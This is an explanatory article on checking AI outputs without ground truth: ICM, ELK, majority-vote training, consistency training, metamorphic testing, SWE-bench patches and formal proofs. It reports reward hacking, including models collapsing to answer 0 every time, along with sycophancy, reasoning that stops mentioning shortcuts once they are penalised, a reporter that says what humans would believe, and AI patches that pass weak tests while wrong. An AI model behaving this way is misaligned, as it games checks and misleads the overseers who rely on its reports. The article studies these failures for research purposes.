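On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so ICM brought out an ability that those annotators couldn't have taught. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its average score matched that of an assistant trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. However, another model scored both assistants, so the comparison depends on how reliable that model's scores are.

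Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of the success, and logical consistency played a limited role. Removing it lowered accuracy only moderately on the misconceptions. It was essential on the helpfulness task, where the search otherwise almost always reached the trivial solution of giving every example the same label.

They also designed a task on which the method had to fail. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the sun counted as better, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. It could still find consistent labels based on the model's ordinary idea of a good poem, but nothing in the model or the instructions indicated that this reader preferred poems that mention the sun. As in the example of the diabetic client's assistant, the method needed a fact about the person it was serving.

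*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods can raise accuracy. It defines coherence as the logarithm of the joint probability of the answers to all the questions, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. ICM maximizes a closely related quantity. Highly coherent answers are easy to compress given what the model learned in pretraining, and compressible answers generalize better if the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the right answers well. The pretraining data therefore provides the missing supervision. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee applies to learning with some labelled examples, and they offer only a conjecture about when coherence is enough without any.

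This theory also implies when the method should fail. If many people hold the same false belief and reason from it consistently, the belief is easy to predict from their writing. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn that such methods may fail where consistent and prominent human beliefs are wrong. ICM's 90.9% on common misconceptions doesn't rule out this failure. Plenty of writers have debunked those misconceptions, so a model can learn from its training data that they are false, which it can't do for an error that nobody has noticed yet.

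### Three stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In a typical benchmark, truth is the most prominent feature, right and wrong examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and used them to test CCS, the principal-component method and several others on Llama 3.1 models. In place of ICM, they tested bootstrapped prompting, a similar method that takes less compute, in which the model labels examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and labels again. Shrivastava and colleagues had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's.

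Canavan and colleagues also included a probe trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. They hoped the probe would also work on harder tasks. Researchers call this kind of transfer *easy-to-hard generalization*.

In the test with prominent distractions, each mathematics problem came with one right and one wrong solution. When the prompt also attributed one of the two answers, picked at random, to a professor, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of verb tense by less than 2. Part of the drop in the professor test may be a sensible response to the prompt, since it can be reasonable to trust a professor without knowing that the answers were assigned at random.

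That excuse doesn't apply to another dataset, in which political statements had uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and for left or right leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions of nearly every method matched its political leaning better than its correctness. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components. A similar problem appeared when the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments. Every method except bootstrapped prompting identified toxic comments about as well as explicit ones, or better.

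The test with unbalanced data is closer to how developers might use such methods, because most examples of an AI system's behavior will be harmless. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. They used the same kind of score as Tan and colleagues used for error detectors, which here is how often a method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. The imbalance can't affect this probe because it doesn't use those examples. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

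Normalisation is one reason to expect poor results from unbalanced data. If every solution in a training set is correct, every example has the same truth value, and subtracting the averages removes it. On mathematics problems, CCS and the principal-component method did get much worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all the solutions were wrong, they did as well as on balanced data or better, although the same argument predicts failure. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising.

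The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as the view that gun ownership is a basic part of personal freedom. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions scores in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured this as the share of the variation in scores that came from within the mathematics items. That share would be 100% if every opinion got the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two sets of scores had the same distribution. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time. A user who relied on the confidence scores would have had little warning that the opinions had no right answer.

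Combining many probes, or mixing unlabelled data with labels for an easy task, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their datasets are unrealistic and that they didn't test methods that involve fine-tuning the model, which ICM used for its best results. The researchers could see the failures in all these experiments because they had the right answers. Nobody has the right answers in the cases where such methods would be most useful, so an inadequate method could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

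### Reporting what a human would believe

Better consistency rules could rule out features like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such rules could isolate a model's own knowledge. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and one person's beliefs can obey the same rules as the truth. Burns had suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many.

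If each well-chosen anchor, a question with a known answer, eliminated half of the remaining candidates, ten anchors would reduce a thousand candidates to one. But one candidate is "what well-informed humans believe", which gives the right answer to every question that well-informed humans can answer. Anchors usually come from those questions, so they usually can't eliminate this candidate.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this difficulty a year before CCS. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to humans. Some of these videos look good only because someone has tampered with the camera. The predictor must in some sense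 represent the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the video, so the developers add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for humans to be sure of the answers.

Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* reports what a human would conclude from the video and the actions.

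| What happens | Reporter | Is the diamond there? | Is it missing? | Does the camera show the real room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery | Translator | Yes | No | Yes |
| | Simulator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robbery in plain view | Translator | No | Yes | Yes |
| | Simulator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robbery behind a faked video | Translator | No | Yes | No |
| | Simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

The training cases resemble the first two situations, where the reporters give identical answers. In the third, the simulator is wrong on all three questions, but its answers still satisfy the negation rule and describe a possible vault. If the human labellers make a mistake during training, the simulator matches their labels better than the translator does, because it reproduces the mistake.

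Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing inconsistency across situations as well as within them. Suppose two robberies involve almost the same actions, but only one video shows the tampering. A simulator would report tampering only for that video, which might make a human suspicious. But training against such checks could produce a reporter that gives whatever answers look consistent to a human. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy of this kind always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, people also rely on considerations such as simplicity to choose between consistent stories.

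Passing the consistency checks might still take more computation than reporting truthfully. As the checks cover more situations, a false reporter has to keep its answers consistent across all of them, while the translator can use what the predictor has already computed. A penalty on computation could then favor the translator. Christiano and colleagues argue that this advantage may disappear when the predictor is much more complicated than the human's picture of the world, because translation then takes a lot of computation too. They describe that argument as "very far from watertight" and think a check that strongly favors the translator may exist.

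Entrants in a later contest suggested examining the reporter's internals instead. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one idea, which is to train another model to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations. If that is easy, the reporter probably contains a model of human reasoning, which a simulator needs to work out what a human would conclude.

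## Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train a model to pass consistency checks. Passing is then weaker evidence that the model's answers are correct, because training reinforces every answer that passes, right or wrong. Christiano and colleagues worried that training a reporter this way could teach it to give whatever answers look consistent to a human. Most of the practical evidence comes from a simpler case, in which developers reward a language model for agreeing with itself.

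Researchers can train a model to be consistent by using *reinforcement learning*. The model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics problems with known solutions, the score is usually 1 for the right final answer and 0 for any other. A *majority-vote reward* uses the model's most common answer in place of the known solution, so it can also score answers to problems that nobody has solved.

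### Rewarding the most common answer

The developer samples perhaps 16 answers to a question and takes the most common one as the label. Samples that match the label get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The algorithm then raises the probability of samples that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If all 16 samples agree, they all score the average, so the question contributes nothing to the update.

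Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers 25% of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote, so the update makes it more likely and the right answer less likely. Assume that each update doubles the odds of the rewarded answer and reduces the probabilities of all other answers by a common factor. The table compares the result with that of training on the true label.

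| Updates | Wrong answer, majority vote | Right answer, majority vote | Right answer, true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 25.0% | 51.9% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 15.9% | 68.3% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 9.2% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 2.6% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The average reward, which is the share of samples that match the label, rises from 0.40 to 0.999 when the label is the majority vote and from 0.35 to 0.998 when it is the correct answer. A developer who saw only the reward could hardly tell the two runs apart. Voting at the time of use would also return the wrong answer, but the model would keep its 35% chance of giving the right one.

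With only 16 samples, the right answer would win the first vote about 40% of the time, and each win would make the next one more likely. The model could therefore reach the right answer partly by luck, but the reward doesn't favor that answer.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general result in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. If training rewards whichever sampled answer to a question is most common, the probability of the answer the model was already most likely to give converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model learns to give it almost every time and earns full reward for it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

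The result assumes that the vote always picks y*, which takes many samples when two answers are almost equally likely. It also assumes that any penalty for moving away from the original model, which developers often include, is weak. If the penalty has weight λ, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the rewarded answer by e^(1/λ). In the example, the wrong answer's probability would stop at 64% for λ = 1 but pass 99.99% for λ = 0.1. Finally, the result covers one question in isolation, whereas a real update changes the model's answers to every question.

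The benchmark scores Zhang and colleagues report are much less alarming than the theorem. Majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 76.4% to 78.2%, matching a standard method that used the true answers. But they also report that performance under the majority-vote reward collapsed as training went on.

To address this, they reward consistency within the reasoning. At each step, they measure which of the sampled final answers the model assigns the highest probability. On MMLU questions, the sample's own final answer was the most likely one at 82% of steps when it was right and 24% when it was wrong. Training on this signal brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 68.2% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% for the majority vote. However, the model can still satisfy the reward trivially by ending every sample in the same answer, because every step counts as consistent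 when there is no other answer to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for unlikely reasoning steps to keep the samples varied.

### From improvement to collapse

Shafayat and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to agree with its own answers can improve performance at first and then destroy it if training continues. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how widely this happens in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained small Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 mathematics or science questions, using the most common of 16 sampled answers to each question as its label. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, kept its gains. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose.

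Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after about 500 updates. Rahman and colleagues show two of its responses from update 846. In one, the model had to work out how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. It correctly calculated that this takes 0.2 moles of sucrose, or 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it had to find the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque τ₀ and a friction torque proportional to speed, with constant k. It derived the correct formula, τ₀/k, and again answered 0.

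Both responses earned the full reward of 1, because all the samples ended in 0. The model could still solve the problems, but it had learned to ignore the solution and answer 0, because that was the safest way to match its other samples. Always answering 0 is trivially consistent, like the program that returns 0 for every input and passes every additivity check. Sampling the model repeatedly or rewording the questions would find no inconsistency, but almost any question with a known nonzero answer would show that its answers were wrong.

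Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without such an obvious collapse. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and tracked the share of its samples that gave the majority answer. The share rose much faster with the majority-vote reward than with true labels. Soon after the share reached its ceiling, at around update 125, accuracy stopped improving.

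Accuracy had still risen from 7.5% to 22.1%, so the reward helped before it ran out. Training on the true answers reached 62.7%, but that comparison exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by using majority votes instead. Yang and colleagues tested the model on its training problems, so with true labels it could learn the answers, and they describe that score as an upper bound. They then gave less weight to questions whose samples contained very few distinct answers, and weighted the votes by the model's confidence. These changes raised the average score on three benchmarks from 51.6% to about 54%.

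### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Majority-vote training sometimes corrects a wrong majority answer instead of strengthening it. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a majority-vote reward and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Its majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of them. After 20 updates on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been correct became wrong.

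Their explanation starts from how training combines questions. Each update adds up the contributions of many questions, 256 in this case, and applies the total to weights that the model uses for all of them. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but they estimate that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

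In the earlier example, the wrong label would push the model toward the 40% answer, but the other questions would mostly determine how the model changed. Wrong labels do harm only if their effects reinforce each other. If we think of each effect as an arrow, a hundred equally long arrows add up to one a hundred times as long if they all point the same way, but only about ten times as long if their directions are unrelated. The effects of true labels partly share a direction, so in a large enough batch they outweigh the unrelated errors.

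Wilson and colleagues derive how far wrong labels divert an update. Let B be the number of questions in a batch and ε the share with wrong labels. Let ρ_g be the average alignment between pairs of true-label contributions, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, and let ρ_e be the same for the errors. If errors and true-label contributions are equally long on average, the sideways error R, as a fraction of the true-label update, satisfies

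R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

With ε = 0.3 and ρ_g = 0.02, if the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), R is 0.22 for a batch of 256 and 0.04 for a batch of 10,000. If the errors are as strongly aligned as the true-label contributions (ρ_e = 0.02), R is 0.35 for a batch of 256 and never falls below 0.30, however large the batch. For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 between true-label contributions on questions where the majority answer was right. The alignment between majority-vote errors was at most 0.0004, about what a random reward gives.

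They also compared several rewards on the same responses from a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The last column estimates how closely the direction of each reward's update would match that of the true-label update in a very large batch. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative value means the reward pushes the model away from right answers. Values slightly above 1 come from estimation error.

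| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Match with true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| The answer of one randomly chosen sample | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| True labels, about 20% of scores flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, the same share flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, about 30% flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Longer responses score higher | not applicable | −0.415 |

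Randomly flipping a fifth of the scores did no measurable damage to the direction, but flipping the same share by a rule that selected the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones ruined it. So the pattern in the errors matters more here than their number. For the majority vote, the estimates for all five Qwen and Llama models tested were between 0.997 and 1.013, and none differed significantly from 1.

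Even if each update goes in a good direction, training with the majority-vote reward may not produce the same final result as training with true labels. After 20 updates, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with the majority-vote reward and to 84.5% with true labels. Single-answer accuracy rose by similar amounts, 24 percentage points with the majority-vote reward and 26 with true labels. Majority-vote training therefore mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more often, and true labels did more to improve that answer.

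Agreement also became a worse guide to accuracy. At the start, the average majority-vote reward was 9 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on the training questions. The gap grew to 15 points in the majority-vote run but stayed at 9 to 10 points in the run with true labels.

The training evidence is limited because Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for a short time. They acknowledge that Qwen models can also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, so a Qwen model's gains don't prove that the votes supplied useful information. Errors from successive updates were also slightly aligned, and they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would.

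These findings are compatible with the collapse Rahman and colleagues saw. Their model trained on 64 questions per update, so by update 846 it had gone through its 1,024 questions about 53 times. Wilson and colleagues drew questions about 5,000 times from a pool of 29,000 over 20 updates. They expect the cancellation to fail when a model returns to the same questions often enough for its errors to accumulate. Many questions can also jointly reinforce the habit of answering 0 everywhere, because once 0 starts winning votes on several of them, each reward for it probably makes 0 more likely on the others.

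### The case for optimizing consistency

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train language models for consistency much more broadly. Ordinary training scores each output separately, so it can miss failures that are visible only across outputs. Suppose a model praises a poem to a user who likes it and criticizes the same poem to a user who doesn't. Either reply may seem reasonable, but together they show *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model may also learn a new fact but fail to update its answers to questions that depend on it.

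Their proposal is to score groups of related answers with a function φ, which could be 0 when the answers fit together and −1 when they conflict. Training then maximizes

L(θ) + λ E[φ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L is an ordinary training objective such as matching known answers, E[φ] is the average consistency score, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

One reason to train a model to be consistent is that judging whether two answers conflict is often easier than writing a good answer, and language models can make many such judgements. The method also gets more out of existing data, which matters because developers have already used much of the public text on the internet. Pres and colleagues extend the idea to models' descriptions of themselves. For example, a developer could reward a model for correctly predicting which requests it would refuse. Pres and colleagues think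 a model that explains its own behavior consistently could be worth using in high-stakes work even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people could audit it.

Pres and colleagues don't want perfect consistency, and they recognize that a model can satisfy φ in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. Half of Dragonevskiy's runs training models to avoid Dutch books ended in a similar way. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining consistency training with an objective that rewards helpful and specific answers, or adding it after ordinary training with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

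Combining objectives works only if the ordinary one has enough weight. Suppose a developer gives weight w to accuracy on questions with known answers and 1 − w to agreement on all other questions. A model that tries to solve every problem gets 70% of the known questions right and has 80% agreement on the others. A model that always answers 0 gets none of the known questions right but has 100% agreement. The first model scores higher only if

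0.7w + 0.8(1 − w) > 1 − w

which requires w to be above 2/9, or about 22%. At w = 0.1, training would favor the model that always answers 0. And if a model can recognize the questions with known answers, it can solve those and answer 0 to the rest, which beats both strategies at any w below 1. The known questions therefore have to look like all the others.

A penalty for moving away from the original model also limits collapse. It preserves whatever the model got right but slows the correction of its errors. Neither safeguard ensures that the model settles on the right one of two consistent answers. A model that praises the bad poem to everyone satisfies φ just as well as one that criticizes it to everyone. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models that researchers had built to study such problems. Pres and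 colleagues leave open when consistency training makes a model more robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid.

### Penalizing what a model admits

Training can spoil checks besides agreement. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *shortcuts*, ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. This check works only if the written reasoning matches what the model does.

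Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, just as it can earn a majority-vote reward by solving problems or by repeating one answer. Mentions of shortcuts fall in both cases, so a developer who monitors only the reasoning can't tell which has happened.

### When consistency training helps

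Consistency training works best on a model that already gets most questions right, because most of the labels it generates are then correct. The model's earlier training also matters. Rahman and colleagues got majority-vote training to work on a Llama model where it had previously failed. They first trained the model's base version on about 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, and then on worked solutions with the full reasoning written out. When the solutions left out the reasoning, majority-vote training failed again.

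Wilson and colleagues' analysis suggests training on varied, fresh questions, so that errors have little chance to reinforce each other. Their results also support taking the votes from the current version of the model. Labels from the original, untrained version were almost as accurate, but the updates they produced were a much weaker substitute for updates from true labels.

Consistent errors are therefore more dangerous when they are related to each other. A model may give the same wrong date for a battle in every sample, and that date will always win the vote. But if the mistake is unrelated to the model's other errors, it should have little effect on a large and varied batch. A forecaster who overestimates how quickly legislatures act makes related errors on hundreds of questions, and rewarding those answers strengthens the same false belief each time. For this reason, Wilson and colleagues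 expect true labels to have the greatest advantage in subjects with widespread misconceptions.

The risk also grows with longer training and as more of the reward comes from the model itself. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. Even a small set of questions with known answers provides some of that evidence. If agreement keeps rising while accuracy on those questions stays flat or falls, further training is probably making the model more certain but not more accurate.

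## Software tests and formal proofs

Engineers tested programs without knowing the correct outputs long before language models existed. People often write a program, such as a weather simulation, because nobody can work out the results by hand. Engineers call a source of correct outputs a *test oracle* and the lack of one the *oracle problem*. Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that extra tests cover more of a program's behavior but don't verify the expected results.

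Crashes are an exception, because a tester can recognize one without knowing the right output. But many bugs don't cause a crash. A shop's website that applies a discount twice runs without crashing but charges the wrong price. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, meaning that software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. It notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect.

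### Testing a sine program

In *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed building new tests from ones that a program has apparently passed. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the new output relates to the old one as it should. Fluri and colleagues' chess tests follow the same scheme. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines a *metamorphic relation* as a property that the correct function must have, so such a relation is a consistency rule for programs.

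Suppose a program f should compute the sine of an angle. The sine obeys three well-known relations:

f(−x) = −f(x) (oddness)

f(x + 2π) = f(x) (periodicity)

f(π − x) = f(x) (reflection)

A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies all three relations, and so does one that returns twice the sine. At π/6 (30 degrees), where the sine is 0.5, the doubled program returns 1. It returns −1 at −π/6, and 1 at both 13π/6 and 5π/6, as the relations require. The relations can't detect a wrong scale because multiplying every output by the same number scales both sides of each equation equally.

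To catch the doubled program, we can add a relation that multiplies outputs together. The addition formula is sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Since cos y = sin(π/2 − y), the tester can check it using only the program's own outputs:

f(x + y) = f(x) f(π/2 − y) + f(π/2 − x) f(y)

Doubling every output doubles the left side but quadruples the right. For x = y = π/4, the doubled program gives 2 on the left and 4 on the right, so it fails. The program that always returns 0 still passes. Ruling it out requires an anchor such as sin(π/2) = 1, which also catches the doubled program. The anchor sin(0) = 0 would catch neither, because both programs get that value right.

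A program that returns sin 5x passes every test so far, including the anchor. We can catch it by testing that the sine of x is never larger in size than x. The program fails this test at x = 0.1, where it returns 0.48.

| Program | Three original relations | Addition formula | f(π/2) = 1 | Size of f(x) at most size of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | passes | passes | **fails** | passes |
| 2 sin x | passes | **fails** | **fails** | **fails** |
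| sin 5x | passes | passes | passes | **fails** |
| sin x | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Together these checks leave only the sine, so a program that passed them for every input would be correct.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Few programs come with a list of relations that determines the right answer. Testers can still estimate how good their tests are by *mutation testing*. They make many copies of a program and plant a small fault in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The *mutation score* is the share of these copies that fail at least one test.

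Suppose a tester makes four copies of a correct sine program and plants one fault in each. The first copy adds 0.1 to every output, the second adds 0.1 to every input, the third doubles the output and the fourth reverses its sign. Oddness catches the first two faults, but the other two pass all three original relations, so the score is 50%. Adding the anchor at π/2 catches those two as well and raises the score to 100%. A program that computes sin 5x would still pass, but the score doesn't reflect this because nobody planted that fault. The score measures how well the tests detect the planted faults, and it indicates how well they detect other faults only if those are similar.

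A score below 100% doesn't always mean the tests are weak. For example, a program that finds the larger of two numbers might return a if a > b, and b otherwise. Changing > to ≥ doesn't affect the result, because a and b are the same when they are equal, so no test can or should catch the change.

The score also doesn't measure whether the original program is right. Suppose a program that should compute the sine returns twice the sine, and the tester has recorded its outputs as the expected results. If someone plants a "fault" that removes the factor of two, the program becomes correct but fails the tests, and that failure counts toward a high score.

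Mutation scores can help a tester decide which tests to add. *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (2020) reports that metamorphic tests increased the mutation scores of existing test suites for four pieces of numerical software.

### AI-written code that passes its tests

The best-known benchmark for AI-written code, SWE-bench, uses real problem reports from open-source projects. An AI system gets a report and the project's code, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote. Some should fail before the patch and pass after it, and others check that existing features still work. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened.

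A patch can pass SWE-bench's tests and still be wrong. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on passing patches from three AI tools, and 7.8% of those patches failed.

They then had a language model write tests to find cases where the AI's patch and the human fix behaved differently, and found such cases for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 28.6% of the 77 certainly incorrect, and from this estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

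One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With a certain option switched off, SymPy failed to create a point and wrongly reported that it had imaginary coordinates. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The AI's patch skipped the check whenever the option was off, which removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests didn't include such a point.

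Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a form of mutation testing in *SWE-ABS* to find more errors. They first added tests for code that the existing tests never reached. Then they had a language model write patches that were subtly wrong but passed the original tests, and wrote new tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading AI systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In one task, the right fix had to convert a password to text, but the original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed.

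Some of the 2,184 patches may be acceptable. Yu and colleagues loosened the tests they found too specific to the human fix, but they relied on votes among three language models to decide which of the deliberately altered patches were equivalent to that fix.

Human reviewers reject even more. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already adopted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that the maintainers would reject about half of the passing AI patches.

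The result is stronger evidence that a patch can pass the tests without being ready to use than that half of the patches were wrong. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but others for poor style. The AI systems also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old.

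### Tests that reject correct code

A failed test shows that a patch is wrong only if the test is right, just as violating a consistency rule proves an error only if the rule holds. A correct patch can fail, for example, if the test requires an error message that isn't in the problem report. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions.

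METR's maintainers, by contrast, reviewed failed patches on 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, and a faulty test is one reason many models would fail the same task.

Making tests stricter can therefore replace one kind of error with another. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a careful way to add tests to SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training AI systems. For each of 484 passing patches, the researchers had found an input on which it misbehaved, confirming that it was wrong. They kept a new test only if the human fix and every other passing patch not shown to be wrong passed it, and the wrong patch failed it. The tests that survived this and a further screening rejected only 264 of the 484 wrong patches. For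 most of the tasks that got no new tests, every passing patch except the human fix was wrong, so there was no second correct solution to show that a new test was fair.

### Searching for a patch that passes

Weak tests do more harm when a program searches for a patch that passes them. Wu and colleagues describe an analysis of two older repair programs that searched this way through many candidate patches. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude, so a search that stops at the first pass will usually return a wrong patch. In another case, the program under repair was the interpreter for the PHP language, and the patched interpreter was itself used in determining whether it passed its tests.

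Modern coding agents also run tests, revise their code and run the tests again. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B at the point where the agent's own testing first succeeded. In about half of the runs, the agent had tested the file or module that held the benchmark's hidden tests, yet 28% of those patches failed the hidden tests. When the agent had run only other tests from the project, or only a script it wrote itself, 40% failed.

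### What a formal proof covers

Testing covers a sample of inputs, whereas a *formal proof* can cover all of them. The proof shows that a program meets its *specification*, a precise written statement of what the program should do. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A proof checker would accept a proof of this, even though the program would be useless.

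Requiring the output to have the same elements as the input rules out the empty list. But if "same elements" means only that the same values occur in both lists, a program can still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification has to require that each value occurs the same number of times in both. For a list of numbers, only one output then meets both requirements, so a proof that the program meets them shows that it always returns the right list.

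Even this specification doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the sorted one could still be proved correct, although twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

AI has made such proofs much cheaper to produce. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. But the checker can't reject a specification for failing to express what people wanted. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* divides the work accordingly, with AI agents writing the proofs and people reviewing the formal versions of the cryptographic standards and the main properties to be proved.

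Some specifications contain errors. Symbolic Software (2026), in a dispute with the verification company Cryspen, reports that Cryspen's formal specification of an encryption method had computed a different function from the published US standard since the first version of the file. The developers had also told the checker to assume, without proof, that the program matched the specification, so the checker never compared them. According to Symbolic Software, completing the proofs would only have shown that the program computed the wrong function.

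### No crashes in 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which run part of a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. Claude proved that the crashes these tests check for can't happen for any input below a size limit.

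EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed *assertion* (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory.

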